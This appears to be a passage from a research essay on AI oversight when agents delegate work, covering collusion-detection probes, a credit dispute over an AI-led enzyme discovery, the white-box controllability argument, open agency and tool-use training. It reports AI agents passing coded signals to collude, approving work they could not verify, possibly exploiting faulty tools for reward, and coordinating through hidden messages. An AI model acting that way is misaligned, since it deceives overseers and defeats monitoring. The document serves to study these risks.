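Every model reached an AUROC of 1.00 on fields left out of training. A harder test used blackjack. One agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner in ordinary table talk, using a code the two had agreed on in private. The probes had been trained only on committees, but the best method for each model still scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and had examples from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. Transcript readers could tell collusive games from the others only when they had examples of the kind of code involved.

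This is better evidence for activations than the CHIVE comparison gave, probably because the agents were hiding something that their visible messages did not reveal. But the highest scores somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, since no method was best for every model and task, and the operator would have to choose one in advance. AUROC is also a poor guide to performance when false alarms must be rare. In a test on six new kinds of situation, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though in blackjack one method caught them all. The benchmark has only 36 honest runs for the new situations and 20 for blackjack, too few to measure a 1% rate precisely.

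The probes may also have learned to recognise instructions to collude, which only the colluders received. To test this, Rose and colleagues used an environment where nobody told the agents to collude. Two agents reviewed each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug kept them from sending enough text for a proper review. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving work it could not verify. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the next best 0.64, while the other three were close to chance. The agents mentioned collusion in their written reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. They may just have judged the work badly, in which case a probe for collusion would be correct not to flag them.

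The experiments also leave open whether the messages caused the behaviour. The researchers' strictest definition of collusion requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without a given message. They used a weaker, correlational definition because it is not always possible to rerun an agent with a message removed, though they note that the committee task would allow it. The committee agents had no tools, so the results don't show how the probes would respond to an honest mistake in a search result.

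Group methods need activations from every agent. If the agents run on models from different companies, no single company can collect them all. Each company could run its own probe and share only the scores. But scores from different networks are on different scales, so the companies would first have to calibrate them on runs in which they knew the agents were honest.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

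People can dispute where a result came from even when nobody doubts the result. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in DNA data. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing, and biologists first noticed it as an unusual repeated sequence. Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the new discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, and found it in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents worked on the search. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

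Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the Copenhagen team had shared its unpublished research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. In late September, Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* said Mestre suspected that the discovery had drawn on his work.

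*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the controversy continued into October. The Copenhagen team's conversations might have influenced Claude, or Anthropic's scientists might have guided the search more closely than the announcement suggested. A match between two findings does not by itself show that one drew on the other, because two groups can find the same pattern independently when they search the same public databases.

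These explanations predict different things about the records.

| Question | Records that could help answer it | Who is likely to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| How much did people guide the search? | Every instruction the scientists gave the agents, with times | Anthropic |
| Did the Copenhagen team's work enter Claude's training? | Lists of training data; the team's conversations with Claude and their dates | Anthropic; the team for its own conversations |
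| Did Anthropic's biologists see that work? | Access logs for users' conversations | Anthropic |
| When did each group recognise the system? | Dated notes and drafts; the agents' transcripts | Each group |

The agents' transcripts would be especially useful for judging how much the scientists guided them. If the scientists asked for unusual repeats near a particular family of enzymes, much of the insight was theirs, but if they asked only for uncharacterised proteins and an agent noticed the repeats, Anthropic's description would be fair. With about 950 agents, the record could be very long, so a reader would probably need software to find the first mention of the repeats and trace what led to it.

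Activations could not show who deserves the credit. They might show that an agent represented the pattern before any database returned it, which would suggest that the model already knew something about it. But weights don't record where a model learned something, so this finding would not show whether the knowledge came from the Copenhagen team's conversations or from a published paper.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same databases and instructions, but no web access, to a version of Claude whose training data ended before the Copenhagen team first described the system to Claude. If that version also found the system, the discovery would not have required the team's work. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model may also be less capable, and a search by hundreds of agents may not turn up the same thing twice.

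## Does delegation weaken the case for optimism from white-box access?

Some researchers think advanced AI will be fairly easy to control because developers can read and change every number inside it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The argument is harder to assess when a Python interpreter, a search engine or another company's model produces the result.

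### The white-box argument

*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the main steps of the essay's argument, which begins by comparing AIs with human brains. If people could observe and modify everything in a human brain, algorithms could calculate exactly which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. Nobody can do that, so parents and teachers have to work from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. Pope and Belrose call AIs white boxes because developers can see and alter all their internal workings.

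Training makes use of this access. Software expresses the fault in a model's output as a number L and calculates the gradient ∇L, which gives the effect on L of a small change in each weight. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces L:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and η sets the size of the step. Nobody has to find the circuit responsible for a fault before correcting it. Pope and Belrose argue that this leaves little room for a secret plan to kill people, because training would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. They add that developers control everything an AI perceives and can reset its memory between experiments, so it can't adapt to them.

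Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about AI, wishes everyone would drop the terms "white box" and "black box", which mean different things in different fields. He offers two statements that both sides could accept. Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and adjust the weights by gradient descent, which is impossible even with a mouse's brain. But a satisfying explanation of why the model wrote "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas engineers can usually explain an aeroplane's odd behaviour quickly. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone justifies optimism or pessimism.

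Having the weights is therefore far from understanding them. Belrose answers that the argument doesn't require understanding. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose wrote that it holds "basically as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization". Gradient descent works on circuits that nobody can explain, so slow progress in interpretability does not refute the argument.

In another comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks agrees that white-box access is a real advantage but worries about a different weakness, the gap between what looks good to human evaluators and what they want. Gradient descent reduces whatever L measures, so if evaluators miss subtle errors, training can teach a model to make them.

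### Where the argument meets the tool call

None of these replies concerns tools. Delegation raises a separate objection, because access to the weights does not include access to the computation that produced the result. In the multiplication example, a developer could read every activation and adjust every weight without seeing or changing the step that produced 4,371,015,701. How much this matters depends on what handles the call.

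| What a developer can do | The developer's own model | A program on the developer's machine | A remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every step | Yes, but the numbers are hard to interpret | Yes, with a debugger | No |
| Correct it by gradient descent | Yes | No, but the developer can edit the code | No |
| Control what goes in | Yes, apart from what live tools return | Yes | Only the request |
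| Reset it and run it again | Yes | Yes, with the same files and software versions | Not reliably |

Delegating work to a local program weakens the white-box argument only a little. A debugger can show each intermediate value, and a programmer who finds a mistake can correct one line and predict the effect. In this sense, ordinary code is more of a white box than the network that wrote it. The developer loses only training, the method that Pope and Belrose rely on most, because an interpreter has no weights to train.

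Remote services are a bigger problem because they also undermine the essay's claims about perception and repeatable experiments. A live search engine returns whatever is on the web that day, so the developer no longer controls everything the agent perceives. Belrose points out that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short or roll it back to an earlier state. They can roll back the model and files on their own machines, but doing so does not recall an email the model has already sent.

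Text that an agent stores between tasks complicates the argument about secret plans. Suppose an agent has written a harmful instruction into a file that it reads at the start of every task. Gradient descent can change how the model responds to the file, but the instruction stays there until somebody deletes it. A developer who finds the file, though, can delete the instruction, rerun the agent and see what changes, whereas no comparable edit is possible for a plan spread across millions of weights.

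### Moving work into the open

Stored text and programs are easier to inspect than weights, so moving work out of a network and into programs and messages can make the whole system easier to inspect. This seems to be the best reply to the objection that delegation weakens the case for optimism from white-box access.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses the term "open agency" for the general strategy of building a transparent agent out of opaque parts. Interpretability, by contrast, tries to make the parts themselves less opaque. Carlsmith compares open agency to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but the company operates through memos, plans and written justifications, and someone who has all of them can learn a good deal about what it is doing. This works only if the documents reflect what drives the company's behaviour.

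A program meets this condition better than a memo, at least for the calculation itself, because the interpreter runs the same text that a reader sees. Anyone can read `print(36 + 59)`, but researchers needed an attribution graph and interventions to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku added the same two numbers.

Carlsmith expects open agency to have disadvantages for developers. They might reach a given level of ability faster and more cheaply if the system's reasoning didn't have to be readable and its parts could share an opaque memory. These disadvantages should grow as more of the important thinking moves into readable form. But moving exact calculation into code seems to have no such disadvantage. Models solve more problems with Python than without it, so developers already have a commercial reason to use code for arithmetic and search. Carlsmith's concern applies more to planning and judgement,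 where the readable alternative is a long explanation in words.

Carlsmith warns that interpretability researchers may never examine a large network thoroughly enough to be confident they have missed nothing important, and that a superhuman system may use concepts people cannot grasp. He still thinks interpretability could be very useful, especially if AI systems do much of the research, because experiments give fairly clear feedback on whether an explanation is right.

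### A boundary that can move

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the same division of labour as a choice about where to put control. A learned core produces text, and an engineered runtime, or scaffold, turns the text into actions. The paper names the boundary between them after Descartes's separation of mind and body but makes no claim about minds. The scaffold determines which tools exist, what the system remembers, when it retries and when it stops. Everything that crosses the boundary has to be text that software can parse, so developers can log it, block certain requests or run code in a sandbox without retraining the model.

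The paper also warns that this boundary "can look more legible than it is". A model's tool calls and its explanations of them appear in the same channel, and an explanation may be plausible yet have played no part in producing the call. A log records both accurately, so a reader can confirm from it that the code ran, but not that the model ran it for the stated reason.

Small changes to a scaffold can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. A model may seem weak because its tools are badly connected, and a minor fix can then make it much more capable. Inspecting the weights under one scaffold may therefore reveal little about how the same weights behave under another. In experiments by Paturi and colleagues, for example, most models answered easy questions less accurately when offered an unnecessary tool, although their weights had not changed.

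The boundary between model and scaffold can also move. When developers train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool calls, decisions about when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors can shift from the scaffold into the weights. Companies may also sell the model and scaffold as one product, which hides the boundary from customers. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this trend will continue unless developers resist it, and that it will make agents more capable but harder for outsiders to oversee. The white-box argument makes the trend look less worrying, because developers can apply gradient-based methods to a decision once it is in the weights. But when a stopping rule moves from the scaffold's code into the weights, auditors can no longer simply read it, and interpretability researchers have to find it.

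### A readable program with an unexplained number

Open agency works best when the program is short and the log is complete. Even then, the program may depend on a choice that its text does not explain. Suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A scores 9 out of 10 on price and 4 on delivery, while supplier B scores 6 and 9. The agent writes a program with this line:

```
score = 0.7 * price + 0.3 * delivery
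```

Supplier A scores 7.5 and supplier B scores 6.9, so the agent recommends A. With equal weights, B would have won by 7.5 to 6.5. B wins whenever the weight on price is below 0.625.

A reader can work all this out from the code, but not why the model chose 0.7. The model may have inferred from the conversation that the user was short of money, or it may have favoured A from the start and picked a number that made A win. It chose the number in its own forward passes, so its activations might contain evidence about the reason. An experiment is a safer place to start, because tools for reading activations did not improve a transcript reader's predictions in the CHIVE tests. The developer could swap the suppliers' names, leave their scores alone and run the model many times. If the weight on price changed with the names, the names had influenced it.

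Such choices are harder to notice in longer programs. A person can question one number in a ten-line script, but a script of several thousand lines may contain hundreds of defaults, thresholds and exceptions. All of them are open to inspection, but a reviewer with only an afternoon will check just a few.

The reply is even weaker when the tool is another model. Messages between two models are readable, but the employees in the corporation analogy may then have plans of their own. Carlsmith worries that opaque components could coordinate through hidden signals in their messages, or even without communicating, by reasoning about what the others are likely to do. Possible safeguards include using components too limited to form such plans, paraphrasing messages to destroy hidden signals, and altering the written reasoning to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. A developer who rents the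 second model from another company can paraphrase its messages, but may have no way to alter its reasoning or find out how capable it is.

### What training can reach

Pope and Belrose's argument depends more on gradients than on reading, so it matters which parts of a tool-using system gradients can reach. Take a run with one call. Given a prompt x, the model writes a call y₀, the tool returns r, and the model writes an answer y₁. The probability of the whole run is

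P(y₀, r, y₁ | x) = π(y₀ | x) · T(r | y₀) · π(y₁ | x, y₀, r),

where π is the model and T is the tool. Reinforcement learning makes successful runs more probable by adjusting the weights, and for this it needs the gradient of the logarithm of P. The weights do not appear in T, so that term vanishes:

∇ log P = ∇ log π(y₀ | x) + ∇ log π(y₁ | x, y₀, r).

The first term covers the decision to make a call and the text of the call. The second covers what the model does with the return. Training software usually achieves this by masking the returned tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss. In training on worked examples, masking also reduces the risk that the model learns to write a plausible output instead of waiting for the real one.

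Even with masking, training can teach a model to copy a returned result, check it or ignore it. The model's answer depends on r, so the gradient of the second term also adjusts the weights that process the returned digits. Training the model cannot fix a bug in the solver, but the model may learn to avoid the faulty function, or to exploit it if faulty results earn a high reward.

A model that receives delegated work has its own weights, so somebody could train it too. If the orchestrator and sub-agent are copies of one network, a developer can train on text from both and improve both roles together. A customer of a remote service can train only its own model to write better requests and treat the replies more carefully.

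### Giving each step its own credit

The gradient has to reach the right parts of a run and also push them in the right direction. Suppose a model searches well, misreads the result and gives a wrong answer. A method that gives the whole run a single score would discourage the good search along with the misreading.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) describes a training method called CARL that scores the steps separately. It divides a run wherever a tool call changes the context. The model writes the call in one segment, extracts what it needs from the result in the next, and answers in the last. At each boundary, a critic (a small network attached to the model) estimates the probability V that the final answer will be correct. Each segment's credit is the change in V, except that the last segment's credit is the final reward (1 or 0) minus the previous V. In an invented case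 where the model finds the right page but extracts the wrong fact, the numbers could be as follows.

| Segment | Before | After | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Extraction | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The credits add up to −0.40, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting estimate of 0.40. The search gets positive credit even though the run failed. The critic isn't always right. In the experiments, its estimate rose after 79.4% of successful extractions and fell after 72.1% of extractions that lost an answer the tool had found.

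The researchers compared CARL with two versions of Search-R1, an existing method for training models to use a search engine. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The researchers counted a question as answerable without tools if the original model got it right at least once in five attempts.

| Training method | Tool use on questions that needed it | Tool use on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
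|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, one score per run | 96.2% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Search-R1, credit by token | 95.4% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| CARL | 97.8% | 38.6% | 87.0% |

CARL more than halved unnecessary tool use and raised accuracy on the same questions. Kumar and colleagues also report that the model invented fewer answers to questions that needed a tool. The methods differ in several ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of separate credit. A more controlled test, on a model with 3 billion weights, isolated that effect by letting credit from all later segments flow back to each earlier one. Average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 48.0% to 40.9%.

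These results support Pope and Belrose in one respect. Although gradients can't enter the tool, they can strongly affect how often and how well a model uses it. They also affect what evidence researchers have afterwards. When a trained model answers from its weights instead of searching, more of the relevant computation is in its activations, but there is no search log.

The same study also shows the limits of training the model. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked searches, CARL scored 30.4%, compared with 22.1% for the better version of Search-R1. The researchers traced 48% of CARL's remaining errors to irrelevant search results and another 14% to badly worded queries. Further training could improve the queries, but not the search engine. Switching to a commercial search engine raised accuracy to 45.0%, a larger gain than the new training method had produced.

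CARL also makes complete logs more important. After each call, software deletes the tool's raw output from the context and keeps only the model's extract. This makes masking unnecessary, because no returned tokens remain in the text the model trains on, but it also means later forward passes can't use the original output. If Opus 4.6 had worked this way when the rigged tool returned 492, and had written 491 in its extract, the conflict would have been missing from the later context and visible only in a log kept outside the model.

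### The model or the whole system?

Pope and Belrose are mainly concerned with what an AI will try to do. A Python interpreter has no aims, so any dangerous aims in a system built from one model and some ordinary tools most likely come from the model's weights or from instructions it has read. Training can adjust the weights through gradients, and people can read the instructions. Delegation in such a system therefore does little to weaken the argument about motives, or Marks's worry about what training actually rewards. Letting a remote model make important decisions weakens the argument much more, because that model's developer has white-box access but the people who depend on the model do not.

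Anyone who wants to know why a particular answer was wrong has to look at the whole system. Complete knowledge of CARL's weights would not have explained the errors that came from irrelevant search results, or revealed any overnight change in the search company's ranking.

Logs and programs have the opposite limitation, because they cover only what has already happened. Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty in making AI safe is that developers need to know how an AI will behave when it first gets a real chance to do catastrophic harm, but can't safely test this. No log contains the program the model would write in that situation. To predict it, researchers have to understand the model or study its behaviour in safer cases. Whether the situation can arise at all, though, depends on the tools and permissions in the scaffold.
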